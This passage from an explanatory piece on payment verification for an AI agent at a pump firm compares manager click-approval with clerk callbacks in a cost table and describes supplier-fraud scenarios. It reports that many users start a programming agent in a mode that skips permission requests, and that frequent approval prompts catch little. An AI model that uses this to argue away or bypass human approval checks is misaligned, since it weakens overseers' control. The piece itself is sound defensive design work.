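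Asking people for permission too often also leads them to turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with the programming agent began in a mode that skips permission requests.

### Confirming only new or changed accounts

The pump firm can use attention better by asking for confirmation only when an account is new or has changed. If it adds 30 new suppliers a year, on top of the 30 changed accounts, it would ask about once a week instead of about 12 times per working day.

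The table compares three policies, using the same average loss ($2,100 a year) and cost per phone call as before. Each click to approve a payment costs 25 cents of the manager's time. The detection rates for clicks come from late and early in the sessions of Anthropic's experiment, so they are only illustrative, and the rate for phone calls is a guess.

| Policy | Requests a year | Cost of checking | False accounts caught | Remaining loss | Total cost |
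|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager clicks to approve every payment | 3,000 | $750 | 5% | $1,995 | $2,745 |
| Manager clicks to approve new or changed accounts | 60 | $15 | 17% | $1,743 | $1,758 |
| Clerk phones about new or changed accounts | 60 | $360 | 95% | $105 | $465 |

Having a manager approve every payment with a click costs more than having no check at all. Asking the manager less often helps somewhat, but most of the improvement comes from phoning the supplier, because the supplier knows something the manager does not.

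Before the clerk calls the supplier, the agent can compare each account number with the vendor master file, run the bank's name check and prepare the question to ask. The accounting system, not the skill file, should hold the payment until the clerk records which phone number they called, where they found it and what account number the supplier read out. In another of J.P. Morgan's examples, a company dismissed its bank's warning because it assumed staff had followed the callback procedure, but a junior employee had skipped it.

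A new supplier is harder to check than a change to an existing supplier's account, because the firm has no old phone number to call. The clerk could look for a number online, but criminals create fake websites and search results. A number from a colleague who has visited the supplier is safer, unless that colleague is part of the fraud. If the workshop manager sets up a shell company for pump testing and supplies its phone number, an accomplice will answer the clerk's call and read out the correct account number. The clerk will then know that the account belongs to the company, but will still need to check whether the company tested any pumps.
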